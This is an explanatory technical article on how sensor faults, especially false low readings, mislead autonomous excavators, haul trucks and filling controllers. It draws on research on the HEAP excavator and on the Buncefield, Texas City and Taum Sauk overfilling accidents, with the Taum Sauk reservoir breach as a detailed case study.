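# Robustness of autonomous industrial machines to faulty sensor readings

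## Unattended industrial machines and how they use sensors

An unattended industrial machine, such as a driverless haul truck, an excavator with an empty cab or an automatic pumping plant, does heavy or continuous work without anyone at the machine watching it all the time, though someone may supervise from elsewhere. These machines act on sensor readings, some of which are false. A sensor fault is a defect in a sensor, its mounting or its data path that makes the output differ from the true value by more than the sensor's stated error. One result is a false shortage, a reading that shows too little of something, such as material, fuel or liquid in a tank, when there is enough. Machines usually respond to a shortage by fetching or adding more, so a false one can keep a machine working when it should have stopped.

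### From sensor reading to movement

Most of these machines repeat the same loop. Software reads the sensors and computes a state estimate, which is its best guess about the current state of the machine and its surroundings. A planner uses that estimate and the goal to choose the next actions, and controllers turn those actions into commands for motors or valves.

HEAP, a 12-ton excavator on four wheeled legs, is a well-documented case. Jud, Kerscher and colleagues (2021), in *HEAP*, explain how their group at ETH Zurich turned a commercial machine into a robot, and what each of its sensors supplies:

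- Two satellite antennas give the position of the cabin on the site, with corrections from fixed base stations that arrive over the internet.
- Inertial measurement units, small packages that sense rotation and acceleration, give the tilt and motion of the cabin, the chassis and the links of the arm.
- Draw-wire encoders, thin cables that pay out as a hydraulic cylinder extends, give the cylinder's position.
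- Pressure sensors in the hydraulics give the force in the cylinders, and so an idea of how hard the bucket is pushing or how much it carries.
- Lidar, which times reflected laser pulses, gives the shape of the ground in three dimensions. The group chose it over cameras because it copes better with heavy dust.

Cameras are still useful for telling one object from another. Grütter, Terenzi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators*, put a stereo camera and a lidar on the same model of excavator. A person marks five pixels on a rock in the camera image, and a neural network then tracks the rock's outline. The software passes 20 lidar points from inside the outline to the digging controller, which has no other information about the rock's shape and position.

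HEAP measures its arm's position redundantly, with both the draw wires and the inertial units, which have different errors. A draw wire follows its cylinder without delay, but loose joints and the long chain of links between cabin and bucket make any bucket position computed from it less accurate. The inertial units give a more accurate bucket position. A change of job can remove this redundancy. For a tree-harvesting trial, the group took off the draw wires because branches could have damaged them. It also added another lidar to locate the machine, because satellite reception was unreliable in dense forest.

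The state estimator merges the readings by comparing each with a prediction. For a satellite antenna, the software predicts the position by adding the antenna's known offset to the estimated position of the cabin, then subtracts this prediction from the receiver's reading to get a residual. The estimator adjusts the estimate to make the residuals small overall, giving more weight to sources with low assumed noise. Engineers can also use the weights to exclude a source. For example, when a wheel leaves the ground, the software can set the assumed noise for that leg so high that its reading no longer affects the estimate.

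A smaller calculation on the same machine makes it easy to see what merging does to a false reading. Two sensors count gear teeth to measure how far the cabin has turned on the chassis, with a coarse resolution of 0.92 degrees, and the inertial units supply a smooth turning rate. The software combines them:

ψ′ = α ψ̃ + (1 − α)(ψ + Δt ψ̇)

Here ψ′ is the new estimate of the angle, ψ̃ the angle from the tooth count, ψ the previous estimate, ψ̇ the turning rate, Δt the time step and α a weight between 0 and 1. If the tooth count is off by a fixed amount d and everything else is right, the error e in the estimate follows e′ = αd + (1 − α)e, which settles at e = d. With α at 0.01 (an illustrative value) and HEAP's 100 updates a second, the error reaches 63 percent of d within one second and 99 percent within five. A glitch lasting a single update would move the estimate by only 1 percent of d.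 Merging therefore damps brief faults, but the full error from a lasting fault ends up in the estimate unless something else corrects it. On HEAP, a third sensor corrects the count whenever the cabin passes its zero mark.

HEAP's planner uses the estimate to work out where to stand, how hard to dig and where to dump. The controllers then find arm motions that stay within the limits of the pump's flow and the cylinders' force and stroke, and that keep the machine's parts a minimum distance apart. Controlled this way, the excavator shaped an S-curved embankment with an average error of 5 centimetres. However, the controller computes the remaining stroke from the measured joint position, so a false joint reading shifts the stroke limit as well as the motion.

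### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of fault, error and failure. In a machine with sensors, the fault is the defect, the error is the wrong value inside the machine, and the failure is the wrong behaviour. *Dependability foundations*, a set of lecture slides on that paper, places failure at the point where the system stops delivering the intended service. According to Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, a fault leads to an error when it is activated, an error leads to a failure when it propagates, and a failure can cause a new fault elsewhere.

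Suppose an excavator loads a truck and weighs each bucketful from its cylinder pressures. One pressure sensor has drifted and reads low, which is a fault. The fault does no harm while the machine is parked. Once loading starts, the software records 18 tons in the truck when there are 22, which is an error. The planner then computes that another bucketful will fit. The resulting failure is that the excavator overloads the truck, which starts its trip carrying too much weight.

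This sequence can be stopped at any step. A technician can replace the sensor, a check can reject the figure of 18 tons, or a fixed cap on bucketfuls per truck can limit the load even if nobody has noticed the drift.

### What the person in the cab contributed

Operators used to stop sensor errors from causing failures, often without thinking of it as a task. For example, someone who has just watched many bucketloads go into a truck will not believe a display that shows it half empty. Catching the error this way requires a second source of information, such as sight, sound or the feel of the machine, and a rough idea of what the reading should be.

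Evidence on how much human operators help by spotting faulty gauges is mostly indirect. Grütter and colleagues observe that operators who dig out boulders rely on sight and touch. In their field tests, human operators succeeded in 83 percent of attempts, compared with 70 percent for the learned controller, but the tests measured digging skill and didn't require anyone to spot a faulty gauge. Jud and colleagues come closer to the question when they write that a human operator can still reason from experience in a task full of unexpected events, where a robot "would simply be stuck."

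A remote supervisor gets only some of the information that an operator on board has. The ETH group built a second machine for remote control and used it to dig a trench through soil that held live ammunition. Five cameras relayed the view with a delay of about a tenth of a second, but the remote operator could not feel whether all four legs were on the ground. Jud and colleagues warn that the machine might have fallen over without its automatic balancing.

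### Machines at work without an operator in 2026

Mines were early adopters of driverless vehicles. Caterpillar claims that its autonomous mining fleet has moved more than 11 billion metric tons and travelled more than 385 million kilometres without a reported injury (Waldschmidt, 2026, *Caterpillar Previews 5 Autonomous Equipment Lines at CES (Video)*). The company has since expanded into quarries. Caterpillar says that driverless 100-ton trucks at Luck Stone's Bull Run quarry in Virginia had hauled more than 2 million tons by January 2026, a little over a year after they started.

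Unattended machines reached building sites later. On 17 August 2026 Bedrock Robotics (2026), a company led by former engineers of the self-driving-car firm Waymo, announced that excavators with its equipment were digging with no operator on three customer sites, including a water treatment plant in Nevada and a large earthwork in Texas. Construction Dive reported in February that the equipment is an add-on kit that uses lidar, GPS and motion sensors. The company says that it tested the machines for a year under human supervision, that a site manager sets the initial plan, and that the excavators need no barriers because they stop when a person comes too close. *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* (Dina, 2026) reports the company's statement that the machines have done paid work since mid-August.

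*Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) cites Kevin Peterson, Bedrock's chief technology officer, as saying that the work so far is rough earthmoving ahead of more detailed jobs. In August the company was fielding only new machines that it had fitted out at its headquarters. Trenching requires a defined path and profile, and in late October a new customer was still only planning to test it, according to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026). A project manager at Sundt, a customer and one of the first three contractors, told the trade magazine ENR that Bedrock's excavators are "about 10% of our utilization" on one project.

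Xataka's *Una empresa está creando el Tesla de las excavadoras* reports that a human supervisor oversees the machines and can intervene. Peterson says the system checks whether it is making progress and will "call home if it gets stuck." This check suits a stalled machine, but it is less obviously useful when a sensor reading falsely indicates a shortage, because a machine that keeps fetching unneeded material is still making progress by its own measure.

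Many in the industry think that full autonomy on building sites is still some way off. In *How Close Is Construction to Fully Autonomous Jobsites?* (Construction Equipment, July 2026), Troy Dahlin argues for gradual automation that depends on people and trusted data, with no fully human-free site in sight. Bedrock's announcement came later but does not refute him, because rough earthwork on a large site is close to the repetitive, well-controlled digging that Jud and colleagues predicted in 2021 robots would soon take over. Sites that keep changing are harder. *Robotics Under Construction* (Uchiito, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a driverless tracked carrier that locates itself by satellite but does not yet adapt to changes around it, and lists navigation over changing terrain among the open problems.

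### Modular and end-to-end control

When nobody is in the cab, a false reading can show up only in the software or in the machine's behaviour, and the software's design affects how early it does. A modular system passes defined intermediate results from one program to the next. For example, *Towards Autonomous Excavation Planning* (2023) divides the software of the excavator HEAP into sensors, mapping and state estimation, excavation planning, motion planning and controllers, and *AES* (2020) describes another excavator with separate perception and planning modules. An end-to-end system trains one neural network to turn sensor data into commands, and nobody has defined what the network's intermediate values mean.

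Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Target Selection to Digging*, built a modular system on a scaled-down hydraulic excavator. Lidar supplies a height map of the pile. The software computes the soil thickness in each 10-centimetre cell, scores the cells, picks a digging target and plans waypoints for the tip of the bucket. A learned controller follows the waypoints. If the bucket heads for a bare patch, an engineer can check the map, scores, target and waypoints in sequence to find the first error.

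A modular design can still hide evidence of an error. In this one, soil thickness is the surface height minus the ground height, or zero if the difference is negative. A negative difference suggests that one of the heights is wrong, since the soil surface can't be lower than the ground under it. The rule records this as zero soil, falsely indicating a shortage if the pile is there.

For the dig itself, the same excavator uses an end-to-end network that takes the camera image and joint states and produces twenty joystick commands. The machine carries out ten of them before the network takes a new image. The boulder controller of Grütter and colleagues is similar. It drags the bucket along hard ground and drives it straight into soft ground without explicitly estimating how hard the ground is. The researchers therefore did not have to write a soil estimator, but there is also no hardness figure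 to compare with a second measurement.

Bedrock Robotics describes its system as an "end-to-end machine learning model" that perceives, plans and executes. The phrase covers many designs, and a company can put separate checks around such a model. Peterson's remarks about self-monitoring suggest that Bedrock has done so. The inspectable values in a modular machine protect it only if a program or person inspects them.

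### Believing a false reading and rejecting a true one

A low reading from a tank gauge may mean that the tank is low or that the gauge is broken. A pump controller can overfill the tank by acting on a broken gauge, or let it run dry by ignoring a working one. Any rule for handling unexpected readings risks both errors. A rule that rejects readings too readily also causes nuisance trips, which are protective stops or alarms when nothing is wrong.

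The balance depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability, given everything else the machine has measured, that the reading is false. Let B be the cost of believing a false reading and R the cost of rejecting a true one, and count the two correct choices as free. Believing has an expected cost of pB and rejecting an expected cost of (1 − p)R, so the machine should believe the reading only when

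p < R / (B + R)

If an overflow costs nine times as much as a dry tank, the controller should act on a low reading only when the chance that it is false is under one in ten. An excavator, however, should stop even on a doubtful detection of a person nearby, because a needless stop wastes minutes and a missed person may die. Moving the threshold makes one kind of mistake rarer but the other more common. Reducing both takes better information, such as readings from a second sensor.

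Zhao and colleagues had to strike this balance when they decided how readily their excavator should switch to a new digging target. The software switches only if the new target beats the current one by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 and holds up for three frames of the lidar map (roughly half a second at the frame rate of their recordings). It keeps the old target through dropouts of up to ten frames (roughly a second and a half). In recordings of motionless piles, where any jump of the target comes from noise, the rule reduced the jumps. Those recordings can't be used to measure how long the rule delays a switch that the excavator should make. The delay was apparently tolerable in three runs of five scoops each, since the excavator completed them without human help on a pile that changed with every scoop.

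The three-confirmation rule does little against a persistent fault. If a lidar bracket slips, the map is wrong in the same way in every frame, so a wrong target can receive three confirmations as quickly as a correct one. The rule also does not limit how far away the new target can be.

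## How a sensor comes to report something false

A healthy sensor reports the true value plus a small random error. If x(t) is the true value at time t, y(t) the reading and n(t) the random error, or noise, then

y(t) = x(t) + n(t)

A fault changes this equation. In *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, Balaban, Saxena and colleagues described the common changes so that they could simulate faults realistically, since few recordings of real faults existed. Their list covers offset, drift, wrong scale, stuck values and loss of signal. The table adds spikes and delay.

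| Fault | What the sensor reports | A possible cause on a working machine |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | y(t) = x(t) + b + n(t) | The mounting of a level sensor slips |
| Slow drift | y(t) = x(t) + b(t) + n(t), with b(t) changing slowly | Long exposure to heat alters a thermometer's wire |
| Wrong scale | y(t) = a·x(t) + n(t), with a not equal to 1 | An overload deforms a load cell, the sensor in a weighing device |
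| Stuck value | y(t) = c | A float jams |
| Dropout | y(t) = 0, or no value at all | Water floods the sensor |
| Spike | y(t) = x(t) + s + n(t), at isolated moments | A satellite receiver briefly follows a reflected signal |
| Delay | y(t) = x(t − τ) + n(t) | A busy radio link holds up messages |

Real faults can mix these forms. They can also come and go, which Balaban and colleagues consider the hardest case to diagnose. Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, list further types. Of these, saturation matters most for machines that fill things. Once the true value passes the top of the sensor's range, the reading stops rising.

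Many sensor faults are harder to notice than a reading of zero from a full tank. Balaban and colleagues call faulty signals "tame" when they stay close to the normal range and follow the true value to some degree, as offset and drift often do. Even a stuck sensor can stick at an ordinary value. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on sensors in smart homes, includes this possibility in its formula.

Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, studied software that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity, such as a battery's charge or a tyre's temperature, from several other sensors. To measure how much one bad input can worsen the estimates, they corrupted one input at a time in ten ways, at 20 levels of severity, for six types of model on nine datasets. Every model did worse in at least one setting than a rule that always guesses the average.

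### Dust, reflections and loose mountings

Dust is a common problem for lidar on building sites. In *Autoware in Construction*, Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026) fitted a large dump truck with lidars and adapted Autoware, an open-source program for self-driving road vehicles, to run it. One laser pulse can produce several echoes, for example from a dust cloud and from the ground behind it. When the lidar kept only the strongest echo, nearby dust dominated the data. Keeping the last echo preserved more of the ground and the objects behind the dust.

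The team also filters out faint echoes, which are typical of dust. Echoes from ground seen through dust are faint too, so the software removes faint points only after it has estimated where the ground is. Removing them earlier would make that estimate unstable.

Dust can look like a solid object. *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) describes tunnel tests in which a vehicle tried to avoid a "wall" of dust that stayed a constant distance ahead of it. Airborne water can hide part of a real object. *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) reports measurements in which water mist in front of a car removed 57 to 63 percent of the laser points on the car's front end. A pile of gravel that lost points in the same way could look smaller than it is. A sensor's protective cover can also cause errors. In *Development and Validation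 of an Integrated LiDAR-Camera System for Real-Time Monitoring* (2026), a protective dome on a lidar for underground mining made objects measure consistently too large.

Satellite receivers work out their position from the travel time of signals, so they need signals to arrive by the direct path. According to Ahmed, Ballal and colleagues in *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons* (2026), if a tall building blocks the direct signal and the receiver follows a reflection, the satellite seems too far away because the reflected signal has travelled further. If the direct signal and the reflection arrive together, the measured distance can be too long or too short. *Mobile robot localization with GNSS multipath detection using pseudorange residuals* (2024) reports distance errors of several metres at most when the direct signal is present, and several tens of metres or more when it is absent.

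Corrections from a fixed base station, which the excavator HEAP uses, do not remove these errors, because the reflections depend on the receiver's surroundings. The errors also change quickly as the machine moves. They pose little risk to an excavator on open ground but a much greater risk to one beside a glass tower. Otsuki and colleagues rate satellite positioning as generally reliable under open skies.

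A problem with its mounting can make even a perfect sensor give false readings. Large trucks often travel to a site in pieces, and workers may remove or move sensors in the process. Otsuki and colleagues point out that someone then has to recalibrate the sensors or check their positions on site, often without the flat ground and distinctive surroundings that the usual methods need. At the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri, level sensors slipped out of position before the reservoir overflowed in 2005. Simulated tests can easily miss this sort of fault. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), for instance, simulates seven kinds of sensor fault, including a detached cable, but leaves out loosened mountings.

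Slow chemical or thermal damage produces drift. Balaban and colleagues note that heat can shift a resistance thermometer's reading by several degrees a year. A spare thermometer of the same type in the same place may not reveal the drift. According to *Automatic drift correction through nonlinear sensing*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, sensors that drift because of contact with the substance they measure are likely to drift at similar rates. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent sensors fail.

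### Errors that arise after the sensor

A correct measurement can become a false reading on its way to the planner. The simplest case is stale data, an old value that the software treats as current. *Alpha* (2026), a test system for robots controlled by language models, simulates this by giving the robot a snapshot of the scene from up to 1.5 seconds earlier. The paper attributes stale data to communication delays, dropped frames and poorly synchronised programs.

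The error in a delayed reading is roughly the delay times the rate of change. If a truck is moving at 10 metres per second, a position reading that is 1.5 seconds old places it 15 metres behind where it is. Such a short delay hardly matters in a tank that fills slowly, but a frozen data feed does. If the level rises 2 centimetres a minute and the latest value is ten minutes old, the level is 20 centimetres higher than the controller has on record.

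Mismatched units cause scale errors, in which every reading is wrong by the same factor. A metric ton is about 1.1 US tons, so if a scale reports a load of 22 metric tons and a program treats the number as US tons, the program underestimates the load by about 9 percent. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes a test system for driverless racing cars that simulates such errors by multiplying a sensor's values by a constant. The system can also add an offset, because inertial measurement units sometimes start up with a large one.

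Some systems mark an out-of-range measurement with a special code, which a later program may decode as an ordinary number. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) lists this as one cause of spikes.

Repairs can also introduce errors. Suppose a level sensor has slipped and reads 30 centimetres too high, and a technician subtracts 30 centimetres in the software. Months later, a colleague who doesn't know about the correction puts the sensor back in place. The reported level is now 30 centimetres too low, although the sensor and its mounting are both in order.

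A mislabelled signal is worse still. If someone swaps the connections of tanks A and B, the value on record for A is

y_A(t) = x_B(t) + n(t)

If the level sensors for tanks A and B are swapped, a controller that receives a low reading for A opens the valve to A. The reading stays low because it comes from B, so the controller keeps pumping. Inspecting either sensor on its own would reveal no fault.

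### Where false shortages come from

Most of the faults in the table can push a reading either up or down, but while a tank fills, a stuck or delayed reading falls behind the rising level and is therefore always too low. The jammed gauge at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, which led to an overflow and explosion in 2005, was a fault of this kind. A dropout that arrives as zero produces the largest possible underestimate.

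In the explosion at the Texas City refinery in the same year, a level instrument misled people rather than an automatic planner. The instrument was a displacer, which measures the level through the buoyant force on a body hanging in the liquid. It reads low in a liquid lighter than the one it was calibrated for. Once the liquid covers the body, a further rise does not change the reading. Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues (2020), in *Texas City Refinery explosion*, report that nobody had calibrated the displacer for the density of the liquid in the tower, and that it indicated 2.7 metres when the true level was 4 metres.

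Hours later the error was far larger. The lead investigator for the US Chemical Safety Board told reporters, according to EHS Today, that the indicator showed the level falling back towards normal from 7:30 in the morning until the explosion at 1:20 in the afternoon. The tower was actually flooding to a height of about 120 feet (37 metres) or more. The reading from a fully covered displacer can fall like this when the liquid warms, because warmer liquid is less dense and gives less buoyancy.

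Weighing has a subtler weakness. A machine can weigh a truck empty and then loaded, and subtract. If the scale has both an offset b and a wrong scale factor a, the difference, leaving noise aside, is

(a·x₂ + b) − (a·x₁ + b) = a(x₂ − x₁)

Subtraction removes the offset but doesn't correct a wrong scale factor. If the scale factor a is 0.9, a load of 20 tons counts as 18. The manufacturer ABB defines an overload of a load cell as a load that permanently changes the cell's characteristics, and one hard drop of rock may be enough to cause this. ICS Schneider's *Checking a load cell after shock overload*, a supplier's guide, describes a fault that a quick check could miss, in which medium loads read correctly but high loads read too low because a mechanical stop engages too early. The error then appears only as the container gets full, when the machine has to decide whether to add more.

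### Counting materials by radio tag

Stock counts also produce false shortages. Although detecting an item's radio tag is good evidence that the item is there, failing to detect it may mean either that the item has gone or that the reader missed the tag.

In *Toward Autonomous Construction Material Inventory Management using a Boston Dynamics SPOT*, Wetzel, Young and Umer (2024) tested how often a tag reader misses tags. They set up a mock storage yard at Auburn University with 100 tags, 25 in each of four zones, and sent a four-legged Spot robot carrying the reader along a fixed route. The robot made ten runs on the route as trained and ten with obstacles in the way, passing the tags once per run.

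On average the reader picked up 76 percent of the tags without obstacles and 78 percent with them, but single runs ranged from 36 to 92 percent. Zones 2 and 4 had different problems. In zone 2, where some tags were 10 feet above the robot and others 2 feet below it, the reader never found more than 17 of the 25. In zone 4, it found all 25 tags in twelve runs, three tags in one run and none in seven. In three of those seven runs the robot never reached the zone because it couldn't find a way round a parked truck. The other four were on the clear route. The researchers suggest that the reader lost power or that wind turned the tags, but they call both explanations conjecture.

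The obstacles even helped in zone 2, probably because a wheelbarrow forced the robot to walk closer to the low tags. An earlier test by the Auburn group, inside a shipping container, missed no tags in 20 cycles. The read rate evidently depends heavily on the layout, so the rate in one yard poorly predicts the rate in another.

A silent tag is weak evidence that an item is missing. If 95 percent of the listed items are in the yard and the reader finds 76 percent of the tags present, then out of 100 listed items, about 23 are present but unread and 5 are absent. About 82 percent of silent tags therefore belong to items that are present. By the cost rule for believing a reading, the system should reorder on a silent tag only if running out costs more than about four and a half times as much as a needless delivery.

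Another pass would improve these odds if misses were independent, but in the trial they often weren't. A robot that cannot get past a truck will miss the whole zone again, and the antenna will again miss a tag that is too low for it to read.

### The record of an underwater robot

The dive reports of Sentry, a robot submarine for deep-sea research, are one of the best records of how autonomous machines fail in the field. Thierauf and Scheutz analysed these reports, most of them for missions of 12 to 24 hours, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*. Of 445 dives, 253 (56.9 percent) had no issues, 168 (37.8 percent) departed from the plan but finished the mission, and 24 (5.4 percent) ended early.

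Their taxonomy describes each failure by cause, condition and effect:

- The cause is hardware, software, the environment or a human mistake.
- The condition records whether the failure is constant or intermittent and which state of the robot or its surroundings goes with it, including whether that state causes the failure or merely coincides with it.
- The effect is an aborted mission, a departure from the expected behaviour, or slow wear that does not yet change the behaviour.

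No single cause accounts for a majority of the failures. Thierauf and Scheutz do not give a share for sensing, and it would be hard to derive one from their categories because sensing problems fall under several causes. For example, they classify a flooded sensor as a hardware problem, but classify it as a software problem when duplicate copies of a program stopped data from important sensors reaching the navigation system. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because the two language models that assigned them agreed fully in 264 of 387 cases, and the researchers settled the other 123 by hand.

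Distinguishing cause from coincidence is useful in practice. In one of their examples, a sensor keeps failing in the middle of a dive, and a timer someone has set to switch it off is a more reasonable explanation than depth. Tessa Lau, chief executive of Dusty Robotics, describes a similar case with robots that print floor plans on building sites. Some drove erratically when first switched on. Her engineers blamed a loose wheel coupling, redesigned it and told customers how to tighten it, which seemed to work. About a year later, they put a robot in a refrigerator and found the real cause, a bought-in component that produced a noisy signal when cold. The robots had warmed up while people were tightening the coupling. Jombo and colleagues call telling sensor faults from machine faults, the distinction Lau's engineers missed, the most significant challenge in the field.

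### Deliberate interference

Thierauf and Scheutz also describe an earlier classification that separates disturbances an opponent aims at a robot from ordinary ones such as wear. Both kinds can affect a reading identically. For example, a slipped bracket and tampered data can produce the same offset. But wear and weather produce absurd values as well as believable ones, while an adversary can choose a value that stays within the normal range, changes at a normal rate and is plausible for the time of day.

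Deliberate tampering weakens arguments from probability. Two separate sensors rarely develop the same false value by chance, so their agreement is normally reassuring, but it is much weaker evidence if one person can alter both. Past failure rates are also of little help, because an adversary may choose a fault that has never happened before.

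## Two overfilling accidents caused by level readings that were too low

In December 2005 two large containers overflowed because their level readings were too low, and nobody had tampered with either. On 11 December petrol ran over the top of a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, and exploded. On 14 December water ran over the wall of the upper reservoir at the Taum Sauk power plant in Missouri and washed away part of the dam.

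### Why a false shortage keeps a filling process running

Automatic filling usually ends when the measured level reaches a set value. Let x be the true level, S the reading at which the controller stops filling, and T the level at which the container overflows. If the sensor reads too low by a fixed amount e, the reading is x − e, and it reaches S only when

x = S + e

The container therefore overflows if e is larger than T − S, the margin between the stopping level and the rim. A smaller error only makes the filling end late.

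A reading stuck below S is worse. Because it never meets the condition for stopping, no margin is large enough, and filling continues until something other than the reading stops it.

Normally, adding liquid raises the level reading, and the controller stops the pump when the reading is high enough. If the reading is falsely low, the pump can stop late or not at all. The alarms and the operator's display often depend on the same reading, so the fault can also prevent the warning that would have led a person to step in.

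When a machine fills a tank, a reading that is too high does much less harm than one that is too low. The pump stops early and leaves the tank partly empty, so some capacity goes unused. The reverse is true when a machine empties a container, because a reading that is too high can let the container run dry.

### Taum Sauk: a reservoir with no spillway

Taum Sauk stored surplus power at night by using two pumps to lift water from a lower reservoir to one on a flattened mountaintop. By day, the water ran back down through the same machines to generate electricity. The upper reservoir held about 5.4 million cubic metres behind a ring-shaped rockfill dam 2 kilometres long, with a 10-foot concrete wall along the top. Operators started and stopped the pumps remotely from Bagnell Dam, on instructions from St. Louis.

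Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006) investigated the failure as an independent panel for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licensed the plant. Their report, *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, lists the lack of a spillway, a channel that safely carries away surplus water, among the main causes. In *Forensic Investigation and Root Cause Analysis*, a study for the plant's owner, Paul C. Rizzo Associates presumes that the designers left out the spillway because no stream fed the reservoir, so only rain and the pumps could fill it. Without a spillway, the dam's safety depended on stopping the pumps in time.

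The wall had also sunk unevenly, by one to two feet. Its lowest panel stood at an elevation of 1,597 feet, while the wall beside the level instruments stood at 1,598.

For years, a measurement error gave the dam some extra protection. Staff checked the water level against a marked gauge on the wall, but the wall had sunk about a foot, so the gauge read a foot too high. AmerenUE, the owner, believes the pumps had therefore been filling the reservoir to 1,595 feet instead of the intended 1,596. New instruments in 2004 removed this error, and the water then rose to 1,596 feet, a foot below the lowest panel. Even properly mounted, the new sensors could be off by 0.58 feet, according to FERC staff's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006).

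### Sensors that moved up the slope

AmerenUE changed the instruments because it was lining the reservoir with plastic sheet to stop leaks. The old instruments had been anchored to the concrete. To avoid bolting through the new liner, the installers ran the sensor pipes down the slope on plates tied to two steel cables and fixed the cables only at the top and bottom.

Three pressure sensors hung inside one of the pipes at an elevation of about 1,500 feet. Each measured the pressure of the water above it. The software calculated the water's depth from that pressure and added the sensor's elevation to get the water level. If a sensor moves up by a height h, it has h less water above it, so the reported level is too low by h if the software still uses the old elevation.

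The fastenings came loose and the pipes bowed sideways. The sensor cables stayed fixed at the top of the wall, so the bend made their path down the slope longer and raised the sensors. FERC calculates that a sideways bow of about 17 feet over a 119-foot span would lift the sensors by 4 feet.

Because all the sensors were in the same pipe, they rose together, a common-cause failure that left the whole error in their average.

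Hendron and colleagues think the pumps were moving the pipes. The readings stayed fairly steady when one pump ran or when water flowed out, but became erratic after the second pump started. This pattern began in early August 2005 and grew stronger until the breach. If Hendron and colleagues are right, filling the reservoir also increased the error that kept the pumps running.

### Warnings in September and October

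On 25 September 2005, winds from the remnants of Hurricane Rita pushed water over the wall. Workers compared the overflow to Niagara Falls, and operators started generating electricity to lower the water level. Repairing the erosion took 79 tons of gravel. FERC learned of the incident only when it investigated the breach.

Two days later, the plant superintendent and a colleague looked over the reservoir wall from the top of their vehicle. The controls indicated 1,596 feet, but the water was within four inches of the top. According to the superintendent's e-mail, the colleague then found one of the three sensors reading a foot higher than the other two and removed it from the average, which then came to about 1,596.2 feet. The superintendent still thought the true level was about 0.4 feet higher, so the colleague added 0.4 feet in the software, for a reading of 1,596.6 feet.

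The e-mail's arithmetic is unclear. If two sensors agree and a third reads a foot higher, dropping the third should lower the average by a third of a foot, from 1,596 to about 1,595.7, but the average rose by 0.2. A sensor that read a foot too low would fit better, because dropping it would raise the average to about 1,596.3. The e-mail may contain a mistake, or ordinary fluctuation in the readings may explain the difference. Hendron and colleagues quote the passage without resolving the discrepancy.

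The 0.4-foot correction was reasonable for that morning. Four inches below the lowest panel would be about 1,596.7 feet, close to the corrected reading, assuming the two men were looking at that part of the wall. But the pipes kept moving, so a fixed correction could not stay accurate.

In early October staff saw that the pipes had bent and understood that the readings were too low. On 7 October they lowered the automatic stop for the last pump from 1,596 to 1,594 feet, which increased the margin T − S from one foot to three. This was a sensible temporary measure as long as the error stayed below three feet, but they had no good way of knowing that it would, because the pipes could bend further.

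A permanent repair needed new fastenings, a diver and a low reservoir. By 23 November the materials had arrived, but AmerenUE was having trouble scheduling the diver and now planned to do the work in spring 2006. FERC found that in the meantime staff checked the level by eye only once a week.

The plant also had a pressure gauge in the powerhouse, at the bottom of the water tunnel, which could indicate the reservoir level when the water was still. At 5:50 on the morning of 13 December, it read 1,595.9 feet while the reservoir sensors read 1,591.7. This 4.2-foot gap was strong but noisy evidence that the sensors were reading too low. The powerhouse gauge was less precise because it had a much larger range, and its difference from the reservoir sensors had varied by several feet over the year, apparently with water temperature. An automatic comparison would have needed a seasonal correction.

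### The night of the breach

The pumps started again on the evening of 13 December. The sensors apparently shifted once more, and for about twelve minutes the reading did not rise although both pumps were running. At about 4:40 the next morning, the controller stopped one pump when the reading reached 1,591.6 feet, and the other kept running.

At 5:15 an operator at Bagnell Dam stopped the last pump by hand. Staff in St. Louis had asked for it to stop just before the automatic limit of 1,594 feet, and the display showed 1,593.7. One pump raised the water by a foot in about fifteen minutes, so the controller would have stopped it four or five minutes later. The operator's judgement could not correct the error because it depended on the same false level reading.

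Hendron and colleagues estimate from a slight slowing in the rise that water started to pour over the lowest panel at about 5:07. Their estimates of the peak run from 1,597.4 to 1,597.9 feet, but they think the water probably did not rise above 1,597.7 feet, where it would have reached the upper of two backup probes. A peak of 1,597.7 feet would mean the final reading was 4 feet too low.

| Elevation in feet | What was there |
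|---|---|
| 1,598.0 | Top of the wall beside the instruments |
| 1,597.7 | Upper backup probe, and the likely limit of the water's rise |
| 1,597.4 | Lower backup probe |
| 1,597.0 | Top of the lowest wall panel |
| 1,594.0 | Reading at which the last pump would have stopped automatically |
| 1,593.7 | Reading when the operator stopped the last pump |

How the error built up is less certain. The panel mainly blames movement of about two feet on the last night, because readings just as high on earlier December days had not led to a breach. But the powerhouse gauge suggests that the sensors were already reading 4.2 feet too low the previous morning, and another two feet of error would put the water far above any of the estimates. Both findings can be right only if the pipes partly straightened in between, which the panel thinks water flowing out could cause.

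Water falling from the 10-foot wall hit the crest of the dam at about 25 feet per second and dug into the rockfill. Once the ground under a section of the wall gave way, much more water could escape. The gap grew to 720 feet wide at the top by the panel's measurement, or 656 feet by FERC's, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. The flood destroyed the home of a state park superintendent, caught motorists on a highway and badly damaged a campground. The lower reservoir held most of the water, which spared the town downstream.

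The remote operators noticed the problem late. One logged abnormal readings at 5:38, when the reservoir was almost empty. Three minutes later, a caller told the county's emergency dispatcher about water on the highway.

The dam itself also contributed to this damage. It was steep and contained a lot of sand and finer material, so it eroded easily. When pumps overfilled a similar reservoir, Cabin Creek in Colorado, the dam survived, probably because it was made of clean, compacted rock and had a gentler slope. The panel treats Taum Sauk's weak dam as a secondary cause and concludes that a spillway able to carry the flow of both pumps would have prevented the failure.

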